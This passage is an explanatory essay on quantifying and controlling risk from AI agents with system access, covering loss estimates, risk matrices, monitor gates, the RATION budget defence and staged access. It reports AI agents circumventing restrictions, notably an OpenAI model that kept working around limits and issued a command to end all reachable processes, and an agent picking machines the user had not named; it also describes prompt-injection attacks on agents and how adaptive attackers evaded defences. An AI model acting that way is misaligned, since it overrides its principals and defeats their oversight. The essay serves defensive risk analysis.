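- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

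If the firm connected its agent to a public bug forum and gave it production credentials, the agent would have all three. The Institute puts the chance that a targeted injection succeeds against such an agent close to 1 unless a person approves its actions or there is some other check. Gray Swan found much lower success rates for the best models, at least within 15 attempts, so this looks too pessimistic as an estimate, though it is more defensible as a planning assumption against a patient attacker.

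### Copies of one model that fail together

When runs of the same model fail in bursts, the expected loss stays the same as long as the losses simply add up. At $2,000 per wiped branch, losing two a year and losing ten at once every five years both average $4,000 a year.

Correlation between failures does change the expected loss when two failures together cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose one copy of the agent maintains the firm's database and another maintains a separate backup. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of deleting the data in its care. If the failures were independent, both would happen on the same day once in 100 million days. But the copies run the same model and might both receive the instruction to free up disk space. If the second fails half the time when the first does, the firm loses both the database and the backup once in 20,000 days,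 5,000 times as often. Likewise, an automatic reviewer built on the agent's model may accept the same mistaken reason that convinced the agent.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) addresses a related problem at banks, where one agent's output is often another's input. Narayanan and Nagaraj draw an arrow from each agent to those that use its output. When an agent fails its tests, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. In their simulation of 17 agents, when a trade-execution agent failed, the system blocked six others and left ten running.

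This limits the spread of errors from one agent to the next. It doesn't cover two agents that share a model but never exchange anything, since no arrow connects them. But the inventory records each agent's model and version, so a bank could search it for agents that are likely to fail together.

For its own estimate, the firm can treat the shared cause as a single scenario. Suppose a faulty update from the vendor makes one run in 20 delete something, and the firm takes two working days to notice. At 80 runs a day, that is 160 runs and about eight deletions. The number of deletions depends on how quickly someone notices, which the firm can test and improve. An insurer that covers a thousand such firms should worry about the same update, because the claims could all arrive in the same week.

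### The chance of a ruinous year

The firm with an approval step has an expected loss of $300,000 a year, but it will not lose that amount in any actual year. It loses nothing in most years and $1.5 million in a bad one, which it may be unable to pay. The average can therefore make the risk look more manageable than it is.

A loss-exceedance curve keeps this information, much as Kaplan and Garrick's ordered list of scenarios does. For each amount, the curve gives the chance of losing at least that much in a year. The table shows three points on each permission set's curve, assuming that attempts occur in 1 in 10,000 runs and are independent of one another.

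| Permission set | $2,000 or more | $10,000 or more | $1,500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Restorable branch | 86% | 5% | practically 0% |
| Production with approval | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Production | 86% | 86% | 86% |

With production credentials and an approval step, the firm is much less likely to lose anything in a given year than with branch access, but far more likely to lose its whole database. The chance of at least one database loss reaches 63% over five years. A manager who looked only at the number of incidents would wrongly choose the production credentials.

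The 18% assumes that the firm knows the attempt rate. With the probabilities it assigned earlier to the three possible rates, the chance of a database loss in the first year is:

0.25 × 86% + 0.50 × 18% + 0.25 × 2% ≈ 31%

With more inputs, a computer can do this by simulation. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) recommends estimating a plausible range for each input, running a Monte Carlo simulation (which repeatedly draws the inputs at random) and comparing the resulting curve with the losses the organisation is willing to accept. For the firm, each simulated year would go as follows.

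1. Draw an attempt rate from the range.
2. Decide at random whether a shared cause, such as a faulty update, occurs that year, and raise the rate for the affected runs if it does.
3. Draw the number of attempts and decide which go through.
4. Draw a loss for each successful deletion, instead of using the same $1.5 million every time.
5. Add up the year's losses.

The estimated chance of losing at least $1.5 million in a year is the share of the 100,000 simulated years in which losses reached that amount. This estimate is only as good as the ranges used in the simulation, and leaving out step 2 will make catastrophic years look too rare.

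A cap on the worst case is useful because it doesn't require an estimate of likelihood. If the agent can reach only the restorable branch, a single incident costs at most $2,000. Even if the agent wiped the branch on all 250 working days in a year, the firm would lose $500,000, a third of the cost of losing the database once. However, the cap holds only if the map of permissions is complete, so the forgotten password would invalidate it.

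### Estimates in money

The FAIR Institute's main example shows why pricing an agent's risk is appealing and how easily the price can be wrong. In the example, a company's agent searches the web for security problems at the company's suppliers and emails them about what it finds. The fear is that it will send a supplier something that reads like a legal threat or blackmail.

The agent scans 500 suppliers a day, and the Institute assumes that one scan in 200 goes wrong. It reports the result as 2.5 bad emails a week, but these figures work out to 2.5 a day. Each email costs between $50,000 and $250,000 in legal fees and settlements, and the Institute estimates the total at $6 million to $12 million a year.

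| Bad emails | Number a year | Yearly loss at $50,000 to $250,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 a week, as stated | 130 | $6.5 million to $32.5 million |
| 2.5 a day, from the inputs | about 910 | $46 million to $228 million |

The Institute's total roughly matches the low end of the weekly count but is several times too low for the daily count. Readers can find this mistake only because the Institute published its inputs rather than just a rating of "high".

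The Institute then adds several safeguards, chiefly that a person must click "send", and expects the yearly loss to fall from $12 million to less than $50,000. To achieve this, the safeguards together must let through fewer than one bad email in 240. That would be an excellent result for someone who reads hundreds of routine messages a day. If the safeguards missed one in ten, as the invented firm's approval step does, the remaining loss would be $1.2 million.

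Kovrr makes two recommendations that would improve such estimates. The first is to label each frequency as either borrowed from similar events or a matter of judgement. For example, theft of an agent's credentials resembles ordinary credential theft, for which loss data exist, but there are no such data for attacks that plant false memories in an agent. The second is to report the result in currency, because a board can compare a dollar figure with its other risks but can't do the same with a score out of ten. This is an advantage, provided the board also sees the range.

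### Ratings from one to five

Many organisations have no dollar estimates and rate their risks on a short scale instead. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singaporean university. The framework lists the risks that come with each of an agent's capabilities, such as running code or searching the web. A team rates each risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. The organisation sets a minimum for each rating, and the team has to address every risk that reaches both minimums.

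One worked example is close to the firm's problem. A hypothetical agent called Vibe Coder builds web apps for people who can't program, and one of its risks is overwriting or deleting database tables or files. Khoo and colleagues rate the impact at 3, because the apps go only to a test environment. They rate the likelihood at 4, because similar tools have failed this way, although they call such failures relatively rare and hard to reproduce. With both minimums at 3, this is one of 25 risks that count as relevant, out of 48 on Vibe Coder's list. For a research agent with a stricter likelihood minimum of 4, ten of 38 risks remain, and 17 safeguards address them.

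The framework lets a team without statistics quickly shorten a long list of risks, and its impact rating correctly depends on what the agent can reach. But the likelihood rating seems to reflect whether a failure has happened somewhere before more than how often it will happen in the team's own deployment. Any rate in the firm's range, from 0.2 to 20 deletions a year, could reasonably receive a likelihood rating of 4.

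Separate minimums for likelihood and impact can also remove the most dangerous risk from the list. If the firm expected to lose its database once a century, it might rate the impact at 5 and the likelihood at 1. With a minimum of 3 for each, that risk would be left out, even though it could end the business. A firm that uses separate minimums should keep every risk with the highest impact rating on the list, whatever its likelihood.

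Khoo and colleagues avoid the common mistake of multiplying the two ratings. Krisper explains that such ratings are ordinal, meaning the numbers show only an order, like places in a race. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the firm rates a wiped branch 2 for impact and 3 for likelihood, and a lost database 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. The products are 6 and 5, so the wiped branch ranks as the worse risk. If the firm had labelled the same five impact levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the products would be 6 and 16, and the order would reverse even though the risks were the same.

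People also tend to use only part of the scale. The blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) cites an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. When responses cluster like this, the scale sorts most risks into only two groups.

### A score weighted by autonomy

Narayanan and Nagaraj score an agent instead of a single risk:

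R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the greatest harm a wrong output could do, rated from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T adds up the agent's tools, weighted by how hard their effects are to undo: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading outside data, 2.5 for reversible changes and 5 for irreversible ones. T is capped at 20, so the highest possible score is 38. An agent that scores 28.5 or more is in tier 1, which gets the strictest testing. Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and everything below that is tier 3.

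The limit on T keeps an agent from scoring high just because it has many tools. One agent in the simulation has 60 tools, all for reading documents. Adding up its tools would give it a score of 32, near those of the riskiest agents, whereas the formula gives it 9.2.

With plausible ratings, the firm's permission sets score as follows.

| Permission set (invented ratings) | I | A | T | Score | Tier | Expected loss a year |
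|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3 | $0 |
| Restorable branch | 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 3 | $4,000 |
| Production with approval | 9 | 1 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 3 | $300,000 |
| Production | 10 | 5 | 8.0 | 33.2 | 1 | $3,000,000 |

The order of the scores matches that of the expected losses, but production with approval scores almost the same as the branch, although its expected loss is 75 times as large. The approval step lowers A from 5 to 1, which removes most of the score because A multiplies the impact. Narayanan and Nagaraj require tests with hostile prompts for tier 1 and only a check of the outputs for tier 3. The agent that can delete the database would therefore skip the tests with hostile prompts because of an approval step that misses one deletion in ten.

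The score doesn't include likelihood, so replacing a careless model with a careful one leaves it unchanged. That is acceptable for deciding how thoroughly a bank should test an agent before anyone knows how it behaves, which is the score's purpose, but the score can't replace an estimate of losses. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the limit of 20 for their simulation and say that a real organisation would have to set the limit using its own data.

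### Cox's objections to risk matrices

Organisations often combine ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) made four objections to these matrices that now dominate the debate.

The first is poor resolution. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and they can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

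Cox's second objection is that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats Cox's example, which uses an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated medium risk and the second high. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

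Such errors are most common when severe events are rare and mild ones frequent. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's proof, which uses a two-by-two matrix. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and count as high above 0.5. If frequency always equals 0.9 minus severity, a risk with 0.45 for both is in the green low-low cell and has a product of about 0.20. A risk with severity 0.8 and frequency 0.1 is in a yellow cell, but its product is only 0.08. Every yellow risk in this example is smaller than every green one, so ranking the risks by coin toss would be more accurate than using the matrix.

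Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many, if not most, uses of risk matrices, because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents. The pattern probably holds for agents too. A firm that protects its production database with approvals and narrow permissions makes the most expensive deletion the rarest, even if its agents delete scratch files every week.

Cox also worked out how a matrix should look if it is to agree with the product of likelihood and impact as far as possible. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out his three conditions:

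- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one.
- A small increase in likelihood and impact never moves a risk straight from green to red.
- As far as possible, equal risks get the same colour, at least at the red and green ends.

For a grid with three levels on each side, only one colouring meets all three. The lowest row and the leftmost column are green, the top right cell is red and the rest are yellow. Risks with the same product of likelihood and loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards. Every such curve cuts across cells, because the cells' edges are horizontal or vertical. The lowest row includes likelihoods close to zero, where even an enormous loss gives a tiny product, so none of its cells can be red.

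A logically consistent matrix therefore colours the firm's rare loss of the database green. This follows from treating risk as a product, and it has the same weakness as the average. In practice, many matrices don't meet even Cox's conditions. A review in the Journal of Petroleum Technology found that most of the industry papers it examined had coloured their cells inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

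His other two objections concern what people put into a matrix and what they do with the result. Categories require judgement, and two people may give the same risk opposite ratings. For example, the firm's deletion rate sounds very rare as a chance of 1 in 10,000 per run, but almost certain as a chance of 86% per year. Colours are also a poor guide to spending, because they don't show how much a safeguard would reduce the risk or what it would cost. Deleting an old password takes a few minutes and may do more good than an expensive monitor for some other red risk.

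### What defenders of the matrix reply

Cox himself concluded that organisations should use matrices "with caution" and explain the judgements in them. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant who defends matrices, emphasises this conclusion and argues that many criticisms concern badly designed or misused matrices. He concedes that matrices can produce misleading ratings when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says they are useful because they give senior managers a quick view of the most significant issues without a mass of detail on the rest.

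Vatanpour and colleagues tested the theory on data about infections from blood transfusions in Canada. Rarer infections were indeed more severe, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix had poor resolution, with risks in the green category differing by a factor of 1,000, but it didn't put any of the real infections in the wrong order. To produce an error, the researchers had to generate extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. The test included only 12 infections, none of which reached the high-risk categories, so it is weak evidence that matrices are safe. It does suggest the worst case in Cox's proof may be less common than the proof alone implies.

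They recommend using a matrix as only one input to a decision. It can still start a useful discussion about what might go wrong. But a Wolters Kluwer article suggests that people debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 should instead map accident scenarios and check their safeguards.

Better design removes some of the problems. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) bases the ratings on probabilistic forecasts, so the quality of the warnings can be checked later. Vatanpour and colleagues also mention a proposal to use logarithmic scales, on which each level might cover a factor of ten. The firm could label its likelihood levels "1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000" and its impact levels "$1,000 to $10,000", and so on, then rank each cell by the sum of its two level numbers. Adding works because each step up on either scale multiplies the risk by ten.

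Each cell of this grid covers a hundredfold range of expected loss. The grid always ranks two risks correctly if their expected losses differ by a factor of more than 100. It may tie them if the factor is between ten and 100, and it can reverse their order only if the factor is less than ten. Production credentials would therefore always rank above the branch, because the two expected losses differ by a factor of 750. With the approval step, the factor is 75 and the two could tie.

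*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, a pair of online experiments with 2,699 participants, found that readers understood a matrix with such uneven scales better when its labels reflected the unevenness. The matrix was not always better than plain text, so a firm comparing only four permission sets may do just as well with a few sentences and the dollar figures.

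## How can an estimate decide which permissions an agent gets?

The invented firm can rank its permission sets by expected loss, but it needs a limit to decide which ones to allow. Suppose its owners allow a permission set only if the expected loss stays below $50,000 a year and the chance of losing $1 million or more in a year stays below 1%. These limits are invented, like all the firm's figures.

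Branch access passes even at the highest deletion rate in the firm's range, 1 in 1,000 runs. At that rate, wiped branches cost $40,000 a year and faulty code changes cost another $6,000. The chance that a faulty change destroys the database is 0.4% a year. Production access with an approval step fails even at the lowest rate, 1 in 100,000 runs, because the chance of losing the database is still 2% a year. The firm can therefore decide both cases without narrowing its range of deletion rates.

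A clean record can't justify giving the agent production access any time soon. To stay within the 1% limit, the agent would have to attempt deletions in fewer than 1 in 333,000 runs, and showing that takes about a million clean runs, or 50 years. Adding a backup that the agent's credentials can't open is much faster, because the agent can then no longer cause the million-dollar loss. With that backup, production access with approval passes, costing at most about $40,000 a year if each restoration costs $20,000 in lost business.

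### Approving a change from existing records

Firms also keep changing agents after deploying them. In the AGENT-RISK framework of Zhao and colleagues, a second model, the monitor, scores how risky each tool call looks. Depending on the score, a gate allows the call, refuses it or ends the run. Before switching on a stricter gate, the firm wants to know what effect it would have. A live trial would expose users to the risk, so the method starts with the logs.

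The loss for each complete run depends on whether the task failed, whether the agent did harm, and how many tokens and calls it used. Harm means carrying out an action that breaks a written policy. The firm must also declare how to score a run that the gate stops. In the experiments, such a run counts as a failed task, and its loss includes any harm done and the tokens and calls used before the stop. The experiments also assume that no harm follows the stop, which logs can't confirm.

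To replay a logged run, the method applies the new rule to the recorded scores, without executing anything, up to the first call that the new rule would treat differently. Suppose the old gate ran four calls with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A new gate that acts on scores above 0.94 would differ at the third call. Each run then belongs to one of three groups:

- The two rules agree throughout, so the log gives the loss.
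- The new rule ends the run, so the log gives the loss up to that point and the declared stop value gives the rest.
- The new rule refuses a call and lets the agent try again, so the log can't show what happens next.

The overall chance of harm is the sum over the groups:

P(harm) = P(rules agree, harm) + P(new rule stops the run, harm before the stop) + P(new rule refuses a call, harm before or after)

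The calculation uses a range for runs in the last group. The low end applies if the agent gives up after a refusal, and the high end applies if it breaks the policy whenever it has a step left.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on coding tasks in a sandbox, using 7,200 logged runs in which the gate had let every call through. Harm occurred in about 34% of them. They considered two gates that refuse risky calls and allow retries. They would approve a gate only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its harm rate was at most 25% and the one-sided 95% lower bound on its task success rate was at least 37%.

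| | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate refuses a call | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, after continuing the refused runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live use | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case, since both intervals include 25%. The stricter gate's interval extends above the harm rate without a gate, because nothing in the log rules out that refusals make the agent behave worse. But the researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before each high-scoring call. They restored each state, refused the call and let the agent continue. The results led to the same decisions as live use.

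A simpler calculation that counted every refusal as a stop would have led to the wrong decision in both cases. It estimated the looser gate's harm at just under the 25% ceiling and the stricter gate's task success at only 33.4%.

With the log already available, the reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably. If the calls that produced the log also count, the live test would have needed fewer calls overall.

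In a second experiment, an agent changed bookings for simulated airline customers, and harm was defined as a booking change that broke the airline's written policy. Harm occurred in 51.2% of runs without a gate, 46.2% with a gate that ended the run and 49.8% with a gate that allowed retries, so allowing retries removed most of the gate's benefit. The forecasts for both gates were within 0.1 percentage points of the live results. However, the researchers had agreed to accept any forecast within 3 points, which is more than the retry gate's 1.4-point effect, so passing that test is weak evidence of accuracy by itself.

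The firm should declare its decision rule before it sees any results, because otherwise it can pick a limit that favours approval. The researchers fixed their rule in advance and froze their forecasts before reading the live results. If they had raised the harm ceiling to 30% afterwards, the looser gate would have met it.

The firm also has to decide in advance what to log. In one set of 300 coding runs, logs that recorded when each harm occurred were enough to certify that the harm rate under a stopping gate was at most 6.4%. Without the timing, the lowest limit that could be certified was 15.9%, because nobody could tell whether the harm came before the stop. The EU AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it has no general test for whether those logs are enough to assess a particular change.

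Replay also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the gate. When the researchers announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the share of runs the gate stopped rose by 7 percentage points. When they replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so they couldn't use the old log to draw conclusions about the new model.

This makes the method better suited to removing permissions than to granting them. If the firm's agent has always worked without production credentials, the firm has no logs of how the agent behaves with them.

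A gate's effect on very rare failures is even harder to estimate. Suppose the firm's 20,000 logged runs contain two deletions, and a proposed gate would have refused a call in 200 runs, including those two. From the log alone, the firm can tell only that those 200 runs would contain between zero and 200 deletions with the gate in place. If the firm continues each of them once from a saved state with the gate on and sees no deletion, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three deletions, which is more than the two that occurred without the gate. Ten continuations of each run, all without a deletion, would lower the bound to 0.3, enough to show that the gate helps.

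### Limits on what accumulates during a run

A gate that judges each call separately can miss harm that builds up over a run. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hidden instruction that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

RATION, which Du and colleagues developed mostly at the search company Perplexity, measures the risk of each action, adds it to a running total and compares that total with a limit for the task. The general idea comes from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. RATION takes its limits from two places.

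A language model first extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as a permitted email recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a limit of three emails. RATION then adds limits from past attack-free runs of similar tasks. These are a list of the tools those runs used and a threshold, set at the runs' 95th percentile, for each of three measures: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens. RATION tracks the three measures separately and doesn't combine them into one score.

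During the run, an ordinary program checks every call before it executes.

1. If the call breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that is not on the list, the program blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke.
2. If the call would take a measure above its threshold, or the measure is already above it, the program holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider.
3. After each hold, the program multiplies that threshold by 1.5, and the agent may propose the same call again.

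If q is the original threshold, the threshold after k holds is:

threshold = q × 1.5ᵏ

Suppose q is 12 calls that change data. The program holds the 13th such call, then the 19th, the 28th and the 41st. An agent that insists each time can make 50 of these calls with only four interruptions, so the threshold triggers repeated warnings but doesn't cap the total. It also interrupts harmless work. On each measure, about one ordinary run in 20 exceeds the 95th percentile, which is about 1,000 of the firm's runs a year.

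Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

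These are strong results, particularly because the agents still completed most of their tasks. But most of the protection came from holding the agent to what the user had asked for, and the thresholds from past runs contributed relatively little. On AgentDyn, the explicit limits alone cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%, and the tool list cut them to 5.9%. The thresholds brought the rate down to 1.4%, but also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds didn't reduce successful attacks at all.

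A smaller test is closer to the firm's worry about overreach because it involved no attacker. When a requested web page was missing, the unprotected agent did something unsafe in 10 of 12 runs, typically by probing pages nobody had asked for. With RATION, it did so in none, but with only 12 runs the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

The benchmark conditions also favoured RATION. It set its thresholds using other tasks from the same benchmark, whereas a firm's next task may not resemble its past ones. When Du and colleagues used artificial requests as the history for ASB, the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 80% to 48%. Three of the four main tests used GPT-4.1, an old model, partly so that attacks would succeed often enough to measure.

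Attackers who could adapt to RATION did better. On the telecom tasks, an automated search with up to 200 attempts per task raised the attackers' success rate from 6.4% to 15.7%. All the successful attacks altered the descriptions of tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2%, even after the attacker adapted again.

For the invented firm, RATION's main weakness is that it counts calls. Deleting the customer database can take a single call, just as saving a file does, so the count gives almost no warning. Du and colleagues acknowledge that tools that accept free-form commands, such as a shell, are harder to check. The firm would have to add its own measure, such as the value of the data a command could delete.

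Even a good risk estimate shouldn't give an agent new access. *AIRGuard* (2026), another system that checks actions during a run, uses its estimate only to tighten controls, so a low estimate can't authorise an action that the task or policy doesn't cover. For example, an agent without permission to open the firm's production database couldn't do so even if its command looked harmless.

### Widening access in stages

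Both methods rely on past behaviour, so they can miss failures that first appear in new kinds of work. One response is to start with limited access and widen it as evidence accumulates. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which this approach began with removing access.

OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, where earlier models had given up. Tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour. Some steps looked acceptable individually but led to results that nobody would have approved.

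OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. Then it replayed a "small set", as it calls it, of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

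A replay like this can show that new safeguards meet a minimum requirement by catching the failures that prompted them, but it is much weaker evidence about anything else. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 20 and the safeguards caught every one, they could still miss up to 14% of similar failures. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If it misbehaved again in only 10 of the 20 cases and the safeguards caught all 10, that figure would rise to 26%.

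Both bounds apply only to failures like those OpenAI had already seen. A set of only past failures also can't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work or how often the monitor interrupts good work.

The severity judgement is also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before running, so the severity was low if judged by the outcome, but the reachable impact could have been much greater.

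Restoring limited access was still reasonable, because restricting access limits the harm a missed failure can cause, and monitoring continues to produce evidence. The same replay would not justify a wide release.

Once it has the separate backup, the firm could similarly allow production access with approval for 100 of the 400 runs a year that need live data, and withdraw that access after the first unwanted deletion. If someone notices the deletion promptly, the trial would cost at most $20,000, a loss the firm would have accepted in advance. After 100 clean runs, the firm could conclude only that the rate of completed deletions is probably below 3%.

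### When nobody can list what the agent will do

Many organisations never reach that first stage because assessors expect a full list of what a system will do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a general-purpose agent has no such list. These organisations therefore block the agent or narrow its permissions.

Narrowing an agent's permissions works well for routine procedures, but it can make a more general agent useless. Du and colleagues tested a defence that restricts the available tools on AgentDyn, where agents have to adapt to what they find. The defence stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of its tasks.

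An assessor can instead list what the agent can reach, as the firm does with its map of permissions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives a shorter list of twelve classes of action, graded mainly by how easy they are to reverse. The classes range from actions without side effects to those that extend the agent's own powers, such as creating other agents. Each deployment has a stated set of permitted and prohibited classes.

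By this measure alone, an autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Classes also have gaps, because several agents may together carry out an action that none could perform alone, and an agent with access to a single shell can perform actions from many classes.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests two other approaches. In the first, people approve the agent's plans instead of the agent itself. If a developer spends five minutes reviewing the plan for each of the firm's 400 production runs a year, the reviews take about 33 hours and cost $3,300, compared with $20,000 for doing the work by hand.

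But an agent may depart from its plan, as Sol did when it could not find the three machines the user had named and chose three others. Approval should therefore come with a temporary credential that gives access only to the tables named in the plan. An agent that needs anything else has to submit a new plan. The firm also has to keep the reviewers' workload manageable, and can secretly add known-bad plans to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

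The second approach treats the agent more like an apprentice, who earns trust through a record of good work. This suits granting access in stages, but a few thousand good runs are too few to learn much about a failure that happens once in two million runs. The record also becomes much less useful if the vendor replaces the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that nobody can penalise an AI or hold it accountable, so a person or organisation has to remain responsible for what it does.

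The objection is a good reason not to promise that a general-purpose agent will behave in a particular way, but a much weaker reason not to use an agent when the worst it can do is damage a branch that the firm can restore. The objection is strongest when an agent needs broad, irreversible powers to be useful, because no list of action classes makes those powers safe.

### Who sets the acceptable loss, and who bears it

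The people who choose the limit may not be the ones who bear the losses. In AGENT-RISK, the organisation that runs the agent defines the loss and the harm ceiling. In RATION, the user sets the explicit limits, but the other thresholds come from past runs. If those runs used far more calls than they needed, the thresholds will be too loose, without anyone having decided that this is acceptable. OpenAI judged the severity of its own model's failures and decided when to restore access.

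The invented firm's owners base their limits on the firm's own losses. Suppose 500 customers each lose $4,000 of business while the firm rebuilds its database, for a total of $2 million. The firm's $1.5 million estimate includes only $500,000 in refunds and penalties, so customers bear the other $1.5 million. Including these uncompensated losses would double the estimate. If the firm has only $600,000 in assets, it may go bankrupt, and its creditors will bear part of the loss too. The risk therefore looks smaller to the owners than it is. Zhao and colleagues recommend that any claim about an agent's risk identify the affected parties.

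An insurer that covers part of the loss has a reason to set its own limits. Before the firm changes its agent, the insurer could ask which part of the new risk can be estimated from the logs and which part needs more tests. To set a premium, it would also need to know how much each failure costs, how often the agent runs, what the policy covers and how likely many customers are to claim at once.

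Customers usually can't inspect the firm's logs or check its failure rate, but they can ask for a contract that requires a backup the agent can't reach. They can also ask for proof that the firm has restored data from that backup.
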